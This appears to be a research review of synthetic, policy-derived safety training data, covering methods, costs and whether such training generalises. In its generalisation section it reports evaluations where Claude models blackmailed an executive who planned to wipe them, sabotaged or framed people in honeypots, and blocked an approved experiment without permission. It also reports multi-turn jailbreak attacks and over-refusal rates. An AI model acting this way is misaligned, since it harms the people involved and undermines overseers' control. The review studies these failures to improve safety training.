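
| Method | Average attack success | Safe XSTest prompts answered | General ability |
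|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.5 | 94.4 | 43.8 |
| Policy in the prompt, no training | 19.3 | 85.2 | 44.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on generated answers | 8.0 | 81.6 | 38.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, reward model sees the policy | 7.5 | 82.0 | 43.6 |
| PolicyAlign | 7.0 | 88.8 | 44.6 |

For this model, putting the policy in the prompt helped far less than any of the training methods. The larger Qwen2.5-14B followed a policy in its prompt much better, with an average attack success rate of 7.5%, though PolicyAlign still reduced this to 3.0%.

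PolicyAlign was only one point safer than ordinary fine-tuning. Its main advantages were that it refused fewer safe prompts and didn't make the model worse at other things. Fine-tuning cut the score on a maths test from 53.4% to 40.4%, while PolicyAlign's students scored 54.2%. Part of this difference could be due to who wrote the answers. Fine-tuning trained the student to imitate another model's style, whereas PolicyAlign trained it to answer more as it already would when shown a policy.

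Wu and colleagues say that PolicyAlign keeps over-refusal low, which is true compared with the other methods. But the share of safe prompts that didn't get a full answer rose to 11.2%, double the original model's 5.6%. This isn't surprising, since all the generated prompts are harmful.

The filter turns out to be essential. Wu and colleagues repeated the training with the same number of prompts chosen at random. Their results, converted here to attack success, look like this beside those for ordinary fine-tuning:

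| Method | WildJailbreak | Fortress |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 62.3% | 61.0% |
| PolicyAlign with random prompts | 25.9% | 28.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 13.7% | 17.8% |
| PolicyAlign with filtered prompts | 12.4% | 15.8% |

Without the filter, PolicyAlign is clearly less safe than ordinary fine-tuning. So most of its generated prompts were probably not much use for this kind of training, and the improvement depended on finding the useful ones. Wu and colleagues don't say whether the fine-tuned student was also trained on filtered prompts. If it wasn't, the filter might have helped it too.

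### Medicine, law and finance

Wu and colleagues also tried three professional policies on Qwen2.5-7B. They based these on the ethical principles of the American Medical Association, the American Bar Association's rules of conduct, and the CFA Institute's code for investment professionals. GPT-4o rated how harmful the answers were, from 1 (harmless) to 5:

| Test | Original model | PolicyAlign |
|---|---|---|
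| MedSafetyBench (medicine) | 1.75 | 1.10 |
| GuardSet-X (law) | 3.94 | 2.08 |
| GuardSet-X (finance) | 4.29 | 2.21 |
| TRIDENT (finance) | 1.93 | 1.13 |

The student still answered 98.5% of harmless legal questions and 99.3% of harmless financial ones. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the financial figure to 85.6%. On a medical exam, the score of PolicyAlign's student dropped from 58.9% to 57.3%, while the fine-tuned student's score fell to 46.0%.

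These tests resemble the training material. MedSafetyBench defines medical harm using the same American Medical Association principles that Wu and colleagues used for their policy. GuardSet-X appears to be Kang and colleagues' dataset under a new name, so models wrote its questions from policies, and its legal sources include the American Bar Association. The results are good evidence that the student learned the policies, but weaker evidence of how it would handle questions from real patients and clients.

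Each test is a single text question. Wu and colleagues also assume that the policy is clear, but many real policies aren't. They lightly rewrote each source document into instructions that a model could follow, which required someone to decide, for example, what a lawyer's duty of confidentiality means for a chatbot.

### Is the policy changing behaviour or just style?

In *EOPSA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of self-distillation, but they take their prompts from SafeChain and give the teacher instructions about refusing instead of a full policy. They also look closely at where the teacher and student differ.

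About 8% of the tokens accounted for 80% of the total divergence, but most of those tokens had nothing to do with safety. The instructions had changed the teacher's punctuation and small words, or made it more confident of a word that both models would have chosen anyway. The important differences were at places where, for example, the student would have written "First" and the teacher "But".

EOPSA therefore trains only on tokens where the two models' top choices suggest a change of direction, a concern about the user's intent, or a mention of risk. This leaves about 2% of the tokens. Here are the results for Qwen3-4B, with the average safety rate on four tests and the average over-refusal rate on two:

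| Training | Safety rate | Over-refusal | Reasoning | Tokens trained on per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 1.2% | 74.7% | – |
| STAR-1 | 92.8% | 13.2% | 72.6% | 362 |
| Self-distillation on all tokens | 94.2% | 4.0% | 73.9% | 644 |
| EOPSA | 98.1% | 6.2% | 74.3% | 6 |

Just six tokens per prompt are enough, but over-refusal is slightly higher than with ordinary self-distillation. The difference was larger on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model (14.6% against 5.4%). Training only on the words that begin a refusal may make the model refuse a bit too readily.

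This could be a problem for PolicyAlign's filter, whose score also measures a gap between teacher and student, averaged over the whole answer. A prompt might rank highly mainly because the policy made the teacher more formal. Liu and colleagues didn't test that filter, but they compared ways of choosing 2% of the tokens. Choosing those with the largest divergence gave a safety rate of 85.3%, which was better than choosing at random (80.4%) but worse than choosing by meaning (90.0%).

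Liu and colleagues also found that the more of a harmful answer the student has already written, the less likely the teacher is to rescue it, even with the instructions in view. EOPSA starts with answers of up to 128 tokens and allows longer ones once the teacher can rescue at least 75% of them. PolicyAlign has a fixed limit of 512 tokens, which was the best of the fixed limits that Liu and colleagues tried.

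The two papers disagree about which direction of the divergence to use. Wu and colleagues argue for the reverse version but don't report a comparison. Liu and colleagues tried both and got better safety and reasoning with the original version, but they trained on selected tokens and used reasoning models, so their result doesn't settle which version is better for PolicyAlign.

### Recreating safety data that nobody published

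Sometimes developers need to replace missing safety data rather than cover a new policy. Developers who adapt an open model to a task such as maths often make it less safe by accident. In *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026), training Llama 3 on school maths problems raised its rate of unsafe answers to one set of jailbreaks from 10.5% to 22.9%. Mixing the original safety data into the training would help, but companies rarely publish it.

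In GR-SAP, the model itself writes safety-related prompts and then answers them. The method relies on the model's existing behaviour instead of a written policy, so it can preserve old rules but can't teach new ones. Fang and colleagues remove duplicates and irrelevant prompts, then use a safety classifier to find unsafe answers and revise them. Safety data makes up one tenth of the training data, and the rest is for the new task.

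They tested this on five tasks. These are the average shares of unsafe answers after training:

| Safety data in the mix | Llama 3 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.28% | 0.95% |
| BeaverTails | 31.60% | 14.01% |
| Generated, unprocessed | 5.91% | 0.55% |
| Generated, unsafe answers removed | 4.99% | 0.55% |
| Generated, unsafe answers revised | 0.58% | 0.50% |
| The model's original safety data | Not public | 0.60% |

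OLMo 2 is the only one of their models with public training data, and the generated data protected it at least as well as the original data did. BeaverTails made both models much worse, possibly because more than half of its answers are unsafe and a model that learns to copy answers will copy those too.

Nearly all of Llama 3's improvement came from the revisions. The raw generated data hardly helped, because it mostly showed the model doing what it already did. Finding prompts that the model handled badly and giving it better answers helped more. PolicyAlign's filter selects similar prompts using a different method.

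More safety data didn't always make the model safer. When Fang and colleagues raised the share of safety data from 10% to 30%, Llama 3's rate of unsafe answers to jailbreaks after the maths training rose from 0.86% to 8.07%.

Fang and colleagues also measured how closely the generated prompts resembled OLMo 2's original ones, using MAUVE, a similarity score from 0 to 1. The generated prompts scored 0.455, and three public safety datasets averaged 0.293. This is encouraging, but it compares one training set with another, so it doesn't show that the generated prompts resemble what people type.

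One of the revised examples is also questionable. Llama 3 wrote a prompt asking for a vivid description of a murder scene for a crime novel, and then agreed to help. Fang and colleagues treat this as a safety failure, but many crime writers would call it a normal request. Training a model to refuse it would teach the model to over-refuse, and Fang and colleagues report no test that would detect this.

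### Writing harmless prompts that are hard enough

Models can also write the harmless half of a dataset, where refusals are less of a problem. But it is difficult to make these prompts harder than STAR-1's question about a baking soda volcano.

*The Safety Operator* asked for educational, narrative or ambiguous requests that shared sensitive words with a paired harmful prompt. It avoided prompts that were openly about protection, such as one asking how to prevent an attack, because models almost never refuse them and so they don't test anything. Models refused about 18% to 20% of the requests it used, similar to the rate for the existing set of prompt pairs that the paper extended.

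A few well-chosen prompts can also replace many ordinary ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) searched harmful training prompts for the harmless phrases that models come to associate with refusing, then generated 248 benign prompts around them. Adding these to safety training reduced over-refusal more than adding about 22,000 Alpaca examples.

A model is most likely to make mistakes when it writes harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) divides the work among a generator, a judge and a response writer. The generator has to write prompts that carry some risk and ambiguity but are "fundamentally harmless", for example because either the intent or the action is innocent. If it writes a harmful prompt by mistake and the judge misses it, the response writer will answer it helpfully, and the student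 model will learn to do the same.

### Policies can also produce data for safety classifiers

Many companies put a separate classifier, or guardrail, in front of a model to flag requests that break the rules. Its training data is simpler to generate because each example needs only a label, and adding the label takes almost no work. A program that prompts a model for a message that violates rule 3 can label the result as a violation of rule 3.

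Kang and colleagues used models to write more than 100,000 safety examples. An AI agent first collected more than 150 policies from eight areas, including finance, education and social media, and GPT-4o extracted over 1,000 rules from them. Models then wrote examples that broke each rule and safe counterparts on the same topic. When Kang and colleagues tested 19 existing classifiers on these examples, coverage was very uneven. Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught 60% of violations of online communities' rules but less than 4% of violations based on the EU's AI Act.

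Some labels may be wrong because the model doesn't always write what it was asked to, such as when it writes something harmless instead of a violation. To catch these errors, *BARRED* has several models debate whether the generated data is correct. It starts from a description of the task and a few unlabelled examples.

Another risk is that a classifier memorises one policy and ignores the text of any other. *DynaGuard* (2025) addresses this by using 40,000 different custom policies, each with simulated conversations that follow or break it. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) uses 1,908 pairs, each showing the same image under one policy that blocks it and another that allows it. The classifier can't determine the right answer from the image alone, so it has to read the policy.

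In *UniGuard* (2026), policy-based training data raised a small classifier's score from 64.78 to 70.26 on a test from the same domain as the training policies, but made little difference on two other tests.

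## How much does generated data save, and what still costs money?

A model can write a training example for about a cent. The price of a usable example depends mostly on how many examples fail the checks, and it usually doesn't include pay for the people who wrote the rules and the original prompts.

### Self-Instruct's bill

Wang and colleagues paid OpenAI about $600 to generate the Self-Instruct data and $338 to fine-tune GPT-3 on it. At those 2022 prices, generation cost:

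| Item | Number | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 52,445 | 1.1 cents |
| Instance (an input with its output) | 82,439 | 0.7 cents |
| Fully valid instance | about 44,500 | 1.3 cents |

The last row assumes that 54% of all instances were valid, as in the sample of 200. It doesn't include the cost of finding the invalid ones, which stayed in the training data.

OpenAI charged two cents per 1,000 tokens, so $600 bought about 30 million tokens, or 364 per instance. An average instance has about 40 words, or roughly 55 tokens. Most of the other tokens probably went on prompts, because each request repeated a set of examples. Generating only 16,000 instructions would have cost about $180, and performance on everyday tasks almost levelled off beyond that number.

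The bill doesn't include the researchers' own time. If each of the 175 seed tasks took ten minutes to write, writing them all took about 29 hours. At $30 an hour, that would be $875, more than the cost of generating the other 52,000 tasks.

### How strict filtering changes the price

For STAR-1, DeepSeek-R1 answered 40,961 prompts. Only 2,368 of the records got full marks, and Wang, Tu and colleagues kept 1,000 of those. The cost of each record they kept therefore includes about 41 rounds of generation, classification and scoring.

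The total has to be estimated. The token counts below are assumptions based on the length of the paper's prompt templates and sample record. The GPT-4o bill in *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) works out at $1.25 per million tokens read and $5 per million written, for batched requests. R1 had its own price, but the estimate uses the GPT-4o prices for every step to keep the calculation simple.

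| Step | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost per prompt | Cost for 40,961 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify the prompt | 600 | 20 | 0.09 cents | $35 |
| Write the reasoning and answer | 500 | 500 | 0.31 cents | $128 |
| Score the record | 1,500 | 50 | 0.21 cents | $87 |
| Total | 2,600 | 570 | 0.61 cents | $250 |

A record costs 0.6 cents before filtering. Dividing the $250 among only the records with full marks gives 10.6 cents each, and dividing it among the final 1,000 gives 25 cents. These estimates use 2025 prices. The total would roughly double if R1 wrote 1,500 tokens per prompt instead of 500.

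The filtering still looks like good value. It added less than $250 to the cost of a thousand records, which would have been about $6 unfiltered. Across two student models, training on records with full marks gave a safety rate 11.9 points higher than training on records with middling scores.

### What people cost

Ji and colleagues paid the 70 full-time annotators of BeaverTails an estimated $7.02 to $9.09 an hour. For *SafeSora* (2024), a similar dataset for models that generate video, 28 full-time annotators earned $8.02 to $9.07, more than twice the minimum wage in Beijing. Both projects hired through a data company, so they presumably paid more than the wages alone.

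If all 70 BeaverTails annotators worked eight-hour weekdays for two months, they worked about 24,000 hours and earned between $170,000 and $220,000. That is about $2 for each of the 99,734 distinct prompt-answer pairs. Scoring a STAR-1 record with GPT-4o cost about 0.2 cents, a thousandth as much, but the comparison isn't fair because the $2 covered two rankings and safety judgements from about three people, rather than one model's opinion.

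A fairer comparison is with what people would charge to write STAR-1. At SafeSora's wages, the 25 cents spent on each record would buy less than two minutes of work. The sample record has about 170 words of reasoning and answer, so a person might need ten minutes to write it, at a cost of about $1.40. A thousand records would then cost $1,400 instead of $250. The saving is large as a percentage but only about $1,150 in total, which is not much for a research project. It would be much larger for a dataset of 100,000 records, or for one that needed specialists, who at $60 an hour would charge $10,000 for the same thousand records.

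### The same job at both prices

Levi and colleagues at Zefr, a company that helps advertisers avoid appearing next to risky content, compared human and model labelling. Professional reviewers and six models labelled the same 1,500 social media videos for three kinds of content: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and war; and material for children, which alcohol brands have to avoid. The F1 score combines the share of flagged videos that were really risky with the share of risky videos that were flagged, and a perfect score is 1.

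| Labeller | Cost | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Professional reviewers | $974 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $56 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | $28 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $28 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o mini | $25 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | $419 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.2 11B, on a rented machine | $459 | 0.86 |

The reviewers cost 65 cents per video. The cheapest model was 39 times cheaper, but Llama cost only about half as much as the reviewers and performed worst. Images accounted for $381 of GPT-4o's bill. With only the text and transcripts, it would have cost about $38 and had the same F1 score. The Gemini models did better when given the video.

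The comparison is somewhat biased in the reviewers' favor. They were graded largely against their own labels, because a senior colleague checked only a sample of those labels and corrected the mistakes. The models are also old, and newer ones may do better.

Cheap human labels can be worse than a model's. For *MetaHarm*, Jo and Wojcieszak (2025) paid each crowdworker $2 to label 25 YouTube videos as harmful or harmless. The median worker took about 18 minutes, or 44 seconds per video, and so earned $6.50 an hour. Three workers labeled each video, so the labels cost 24 cents per video.

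The crowd workers barely agreed with one another (0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Their majority vote scored 0.52 at matching trained annotators' labels, where guessing scores 0.5, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.70. The trained annotators were ten communication students, and most videos were labeled by only one of them, so their labels are an imperfect standard too.

### Savings that nobody measured

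Xia and colleagues describe data like MSR-Align as "cost-effective" but don't compare its cost with anything. They also don't report how many records GPT-4o rejected, so the calculation for STAR-1 can't be repeated for MSR-Align. GPT-4o had to process an image for each record, so scoring each one probably cost more than scoring a STAR-1 record.

Wang, Tu and colleagues also call STAR-1 cost-effective, but the figure they give is for training time. It shows that a small dataset is quick to train on and doesn't include the cost of making the dataset.

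Wu and colleagues call PolicyAlign a "low-cost path" to safety, which is plausible. General safety training took 50 steps with 128 answers each, or 6,400 answers of at most 512 tokens. That is at most 3.3 million tokens, which would cost about $16 at GPT-4o's price. The student model wrote these answers itself, so the main expense was computing time for the filter and the training, and the results don't include its cost. Doubling the number of prompts from 500 to 1,000 helped more than doubling it again to 2,000, so there is little reason to generate a huge number of them.

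### Which human jobs are gone?

In this table, "removed" means a model does the job, "reused" means the method relies on work people did for something else, and "skipped" means nobody does the job.

| Method | Writing the rules | Writing or collecting prompts | Writing answers | Labelling or checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | Skipped | Removed, except for 175 seed tasks | Removed | Skipped, except for simple filters |
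| STAR-1 | Remains (8 policies) | Reused | Removed | Removed |
| MSR-Align | Remains (20 policies) | Reused | Removed | Removed |
| PolicyAlign | Reused, with light rewriting | Removed | Removed | Skipped |

All four methods have a model write the answers. PolicyAlign counts as skipping the checks because its filter doesn't test whether an answer is right.

### What still costs money

Deciding what a policy's rules should be is harder than drafting it. STAR-1's policies mostly have an objective and about three rules, which someone could write in an hour. Its policy on sexual content, for example, allows a "PG-13" answer to some requests, and two reasonable people could easily disagree about what that permits. Wang, Tu and colleagues avoided many of the hardest decisions by leaving out prompts that countries handle differently, but a company with customers in those countries can't leave them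 out.

Written policies make later changes cheaper. If one of the eight categories got a new rule, regenerating and rescoring an eighth of the records would cost about $27 at the prices above.

STAR-1's researchers got their prompts for free, but other people had already paid for many of them. At least eight of the 18 source datasets draw, directly or through another dataset, on prompts that crowdworkers wrote for Anthropic. The largest source, WildJailbreak, takes its jailbreak tactics from real users' conversations. OpenAI and DeepSeek also trained the generators, GPT-4o and R1, partly on human judgements, and researchers who use these models pay a small share of that cost in each request. A company building the most capable model of its time may have no better model to generate its data with.

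Someone should audit the finished records by reading a random sample. If 1% of the records were wrong, a sample of 300 would contain at least one mistake about 95% of the time, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. At two minutes each, reading 300 records takes ten hours, which costs about $90 at SafeSora's wages or $600 for a specialist at $60 an hour. The specialist's $600 is more than twice the estimated cost of generating STAR-1.

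The crowdworkers' results in MetaHarm suggest that paying a few well-trained people is better than paying many untrained ones. But even trained people need clear rules. Jo and Wojcieszak's trained students agreed on 87% of labels for addictive content, such as gambling videos, but only 59% for hate and harassment.

Wang, Tu and colleagues added 915 harmless records to STAR-1 to reduce over-refusal. Even with answers of 1,000 tokens, the whole set would cost less than $10, because nearly all of the 1,000 candidates passed the filter. The larger drawback was that the student models gave more unsafe answers, so someone has to retest a model after this kind of repair.

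Labelling harmful material can also affect people's mental health, which these sums don't include. Jo and Wojcieszak regularly checked on their students' emotional state and scheduled breaks. Having a model do most of the work reduces people's exposure to this material, even if they still audit the results.

### When are human labels worth buying?

Levi and colleagues suggest using a model as a first filter and having people review what it flags. They didn't test this, but we can estimate the results from the error rates they report. The estimate in the middle row assumes that people make mistakes on the flagged videos at their usual rate.

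| Who labels the 1,500 videos | Cost | Risky videos missed | Safe videos flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $56 | 19 | 154 |
| Gemini, then people check what it flags | $678 | 44 | 3 |
| People | $974 | 25 | 13 |

Combining Gemini with human reviewers costs 30% less than using people alone and nearly eliminates false alarms. But it misses more risky videos than either alone, because a video gets through if either Gemini or the reviewer misses it. In safety data, a missed harmful request could be paired with a helpful answer, so developers would also want people to check some of the examples that the model labels safe.

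The saving depends on how common risky material is. Over half of these videos were risky, so people still had to review 64% of them. If only 5% were risky, Gemini would flag about 26%, and combining Gemini with human review would cost roughly a third as much as human review alone.

Using people instead of Gemini cost $918 more and avoided about 135 mistakes, or about $7 per mistake. An ordinary training record costs 25 cents to replace, so it's cheaper to discard doubtful ones. Human labelling is more worthwhile for test questions, because a wrong label there distorts every later measurement. It is also more worthwhile for the examples used to adjust a judge, which is why Mu and colleagues labelled 518 answers by hand. Borderline requests also deserve human attention, because strict filters tend to discard them.

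Mixing human and generated examples in training can also help. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3 improved more from training on human-made tasks than on generated data, partly because the human-made tasks resembled the test in style and format. Training on both added 2.1 points over human-made tasks alone. This gain probably came from the variety of the generated tasks, since Wang and colleagues had found that the number of examples per human-made task made little difference. However, this experiment tested general instruction following, and the main experiments on STAR-1, MSR-Align and PolicyAlign don't measure how much adding a few hundred human-written safety records would help.

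Human labels are most useful where models share a mistake. All six models in Levi and colleagues' study classed a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as being about drugs, alcohol or tobacco, probably because of the word "addiction". The human reviewer got it right, but asking a second or third model wouldn't have caught the error. In another case, a reviewer wrongly marked a video about the fictional serial killer Dexter as free of death and injury, and all six models flagged it correctly.

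## Does training on policy-derived data carry over to new situations?

A cheap dataset is worthwhile only if the student can also handle requests that aren't in it. A student trained on the record about the neighbour's wifi might learn the rule about permission, which also covers the neighbour's security camera, or it might learn only to refuse questions about a neighbour's wifi. It would pass a test of similar questions either way, so researchers need tests that are very different from the training data. The tests for STAR-1 and MSR-Align only partly meet this requirement, because both the training data and the tests consist mostly of harmful requests from a user.

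### From conversations to blackmail

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with a failure that its safety data hadn't covered. In fictional scenarios, Claude models worked alone with access to a company's email. In one scenario, the emails reveal that an executive called Kyle is about to have the model wiped and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's shorter summary, *Teaching Claude why*.

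Nearly all of Claude 4's safety data consisted of ordinary chats, with no examples of the model using tools on its own. Kutasov and colleagues think that in situations the data didn't cover, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

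Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average in three honeypots, tests that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research, or frame someone for a crime. To create training data, Claude wrote similar scenarios and answered them, and a judge removed every transcript in which it misbehaved. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts reduced the rate only to 15%.

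Next, they had Claude answer with extra instructions in its system prompt and deleted these before training, which is context distillation again. The best set of instructions told Claude to think carefully about the role of AI agents, be open about its uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. This time the rate fell to about 3%. (The shorter summary attributes this result to rewriting the answers, but the full post describes added instructions.)

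In both datasets a model resists temptation, but in the second it more often explains why. In one sample answer written without the instructions, an AI that inspects damaged boats takes a couple of sentences to rule out sabotaging a rival system. In an answer written with them, another AI's bosses compare it unfairly with a second system. The AI reasons that altering performance data would still falsify records, and decides to raise the unfairness openly. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. But the instructions also made the model more deferential and more open, so the explanations may not account for all of the improvement.

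### Giving advice instead of rehearsing the test

A model trained on copies of a test may score well only because it recognises the test. Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a dataset they call "difficult advice", in which the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should affect more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to pick a number, but suggests letting software act alone only when the action is small and easy to reverse, and asks whether the approval process could be faster.

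| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens | Took the bait |
|---|---|---|
| None of these datasets | – | 22% |
| Honeypots, answers filtered for good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, answers written with ethical instructions | about 29 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice without the final rewrite | not given | 19% |

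The advice data matched the result of the largest honeypot set while using one twenty-eighth as many tokens. (The post's introduction gives its rate as zero, but a later passage says the final rewrite cut the rate 19-fold from 19%, which implies about 1%.) The student model also did better on a broader automated test of its behaviour. Training on honeypots seems to have had a narrower effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did train on them, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training data.

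The last row shows how much the writing of the answers matters. Claude drafted each answer from a prompt that included the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, its long policy on how Claude should think and behave. A new instance of Claude then rewrote the answer to fit that part better. Without the rewrite, the data barely helped, so putting the policy in the generator's prompt wasn't enough. Leaving out the step where Claude improved the users' questions raised the rate only to 2%, which was within the margin of error.

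This is the best evidence so far that policy-derived answers can teach a model something more general than their format. Learning only what good advice looks like probably wouldn't lead a model to leave Kyle alone. But the test covers only three scenarios, and the student model already had all of Claude's other safety training.

A perfect score on these scenarios doesn't guarantee good behaviour in new ones. No Claude model from Haiku 4.5 up to the time of Anthropic's summary resorted to blackmail in the original tests. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, then put newer models in a scenario where an AI research agent objects to an experiment that its team has approved. Five Claude models, from Opus 4.5 onwards, blocked or changed the experiment in 2 to 13 of 20 runs each. They told the team every time, which is much better than sabotaging it secretly,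 but they didn't have permission to intervene. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce failures, partly by testing them on Opus 4.5, so these rates don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

### Teaching the policy as a subject

Kutasov and colleagues also tried teaching the constitution more directly. They had Claude write blog posts, podcast transcripts, academic papers and other documents that discuss it from many angles, including some that criticise it. They then trained a base model, which had only been pretrained, on these documents before ordinary chat training. They call this synthetic document fine-tuning.

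Training on a large set of such documents, with an emphasis on stories about AIs that behave well, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Many of the stories, which weren't about blackmail, showed an AI handling an awkward conversation well while a narrator described its thoughts. Adding about 12,000 of these stories to the other documents cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

This took far more text than the advice data. After training on one set of over 300 million tokens, the blackmail rate was still 25%, and it was continuing to fall at 350 million. The two approaches had different starting points, so their results aren't directly comparable.

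It is unclear whether the models learned to follow the constitution or only to recite it. Models that remembered more of it also blackmailed less often, which Kutasov and colleagues take as a sign that they had partly absorbed it. This evidence is fairly weak, since training on more documents would improve both memory and behaviour even if one didn't cause the other. The models also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

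### Model Spec Midtraining

In May 2026, Li, Wichers and colleagues published a similar method called Model Spec Midtraining. A model spec is a developer's written description of how its model should behave, and midtraining is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. The method first trains the model on synthetic documents about its spec, then fine-tunes it on ordinary examples of good behaviour. The documents are meant to affect what the model learns from those examples.

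Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested the models that Li, Wichers and colleagues had released. These are the rates of harmful actions in agentic scenarios like the blackmail test:

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, reported | Qwen2.5-32B, retested | Qwen3-32B, reported | Qwen3-32B, retested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before alignment training | 68% | 67% | 54% | 51% |
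| Examples only | 48% | 48% | 14% | 14% |
| Documents, then examples | 5% | 3% | 7% | 11% |

The retest again showed a large benefit for Qwen2.5. For Qwen3, the examples had already produced most of the reduction, and the documents lowered the rate by only three more points in the retest.

Li, Wichers and colleagues also compared a spec containing only rules with one that explained the values behind the same rules. With the explanations, models were less likely to reinterpret a rule to justify breaking it. This fits Anthropic's finding about reasons, though Price, Marks and Kutasov worked on both this method and *Teaching Claude Why*.

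A simpler experiment tests whether the documents change what models learn from the examples. One group of models is trained on documents that connect a liking for cream cheese with affordability, and another on documents that connect it with America. Both groups are then trained on examples that only express a liking for cream cheese. If the method works as intended, the first group should favour affordable things in general and the second should become more pro-American.

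The documents might do this by themselves, so Baines and colleagues calculated the extra effect of combining them with the examples:

Extra effect = T(documents and examples) − T(examples only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

T is how strongly the model shows the trait. Suppose T for affordability is 0.40 with neither kind of training, 0.42 with the examples alone, 0.50 with the documents alone and 0.65 with both. The extra effect of combining them is 0.65 − 0.42 − 0.50 + 0.40 = 0.13. It would be zero if the effects of the two kinds of training added up.

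Baines and colleagues tried this on six other models. Of the 12 results, seven were clearly or marginally above zero and five were indistinguishable from zero. Mistral's Nemo had the largest effect for affordability (0.199) but almost none for America (0.010). The researchers had to reconstruct parts of the method and trained each model only once, so some of the inconsistency may be noise.

### A few contrary examples

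In their own main experiment, Baines and colleagues made the ambiguity explicit. An AI clerk assigns crews to trading ships. It could follow a charter with rules about crews' qualifications and whose turn it is, or it could pick the cheapest crew. Both approaches lead to the same choice in all 8,192 training examples, so the model can't learn from the examples which one to follow, but it could learn this from the documents it read beforehand.

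When the two approaches led to different choices, a 110-billion-parameter model trained on text about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and one trained on text about profit picked the cheapest crew 92% of the time. After Baines and colleagues changed 164 of the examples (2%) to favour the opposite approach, the first model followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second picked the cheapest crew 46% of the time.

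In conversation, the first model still showed knowledge of the charter and expressed support for it about as often as before. Asking a model about its policy is therefore a poor way to check whether it will follow that policy.

The same thing happened, less dramatically, with Model Spec Midtraining. Baines and colleagues replaced some of Qwen2.5's training answers with ones that broke the spec:

| Answers that break the spec | Harmful actions, documents then examples | Harmful actions, examples only |
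|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 44% |
| 2% | 31% | 65% |
| 20% | 67% | not given |

The documents helped at every level, but the model returned to its original rate when 20% of the answers were bad. Qwen3 did so only when 80% were bad.

Generated data could easily contain 2% bad answers. STAR-1's filter relied on a single judge, and Self-Instruct didn't check its answers at all. However, the bad answers here all pushed in the same direction, so a generator's scattered mistakes might do less damage. If 2% of the answers were bad, an audit of 300 random records would almost certainly find at least one.

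### Rules without examples

Policies usually contain more rules than a dataset can illustrate. In another experiment, the training examples covered only five of the seven charter clauses that can decide a choice. Models followed those five almost perfectly whether or not they had read the documents. On the other two, reading the documents raised the largest model's score from 19% to 53%, and a 27-billion-parameter model's from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when Baines and colleagues removed worked examples of those two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions.

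Training a model on some rules can make it worse at following others. Baines and colleagues invented a programming language called Python 4, described its rules in documents, and then trained models on examples that used four of the rules. This training reduced the largest model's use of four other rules from 75% to 50% of the problems that called for them. If safety policies work in the same way, a dataset covering five of a policy's eight categories could make a model worse at the other three. Nobody seems to have tested this on STAR-1 or MSR-Align, and learning a programming language is rather different from learning a policy on self-harm.

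### What does a student take from its teacher?

The Anthropic experiments used a capable model as both generator and student. Developers with smaller models usually rely on a stronger teacher, as STAR-1 did. Pathmanathan and Huang tested how much the choice of teacher matters by using Deliberative Alignment's method with seven teachers (1.5 to 70 billion parameters) and six students (0.5 to 14 billion). The prompts came from the larger collection behind STAR-1, and Llama Guard filtered the answers.

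Larger teachers gave safer answers to the training prompts, but their students weren't reliably safer. A teacher that worked well for one student could work badly for another, and reinforcement learning afterwards didn't remove the differences. A developer choosing a teacher would have to train a few students and compare them, because the teacher's own safety rate is a poor guide to how safe its students will be.

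The harm from weak teachers was clearer. When the 14-billion-parameter student learned from the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher, it lost 48% to 57% of its score on tests of maths and general knowledge, presumably because it copied the smaller model's clumsy reasoning along with its refusals.

The training did help in one kind of new situation. Pathmanathan and Huang had another model attack two of the students, rewording its requests over several turns to get past their refusals. Training cut the attacks' success rate from 68% to 18% for the 7-billion-parameter student, but only from 88% to 68% for the 1-billion-parameter student.

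### The old model is still there

Pathmanathan and Huang also had students answer each harmful prompt eight times. Many prompts that got an unsafe answer on the first try got safe answers more than half the time. So the students had learned to refuse these requests but didn't do it consistently.

The unsafe answers had something in common: they were close to what the student's original model would have written. Pathmanathan and Huang measured this by giving the same prompt and answer to the student before and after training, then comparing the two models' internal states at the last token. Each state is a long list of numbers, h, and the usual measure of how closely two such lists point in the same direction is:

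Similarity = (h_after · h_before) / (|h_after| × |h_before|)

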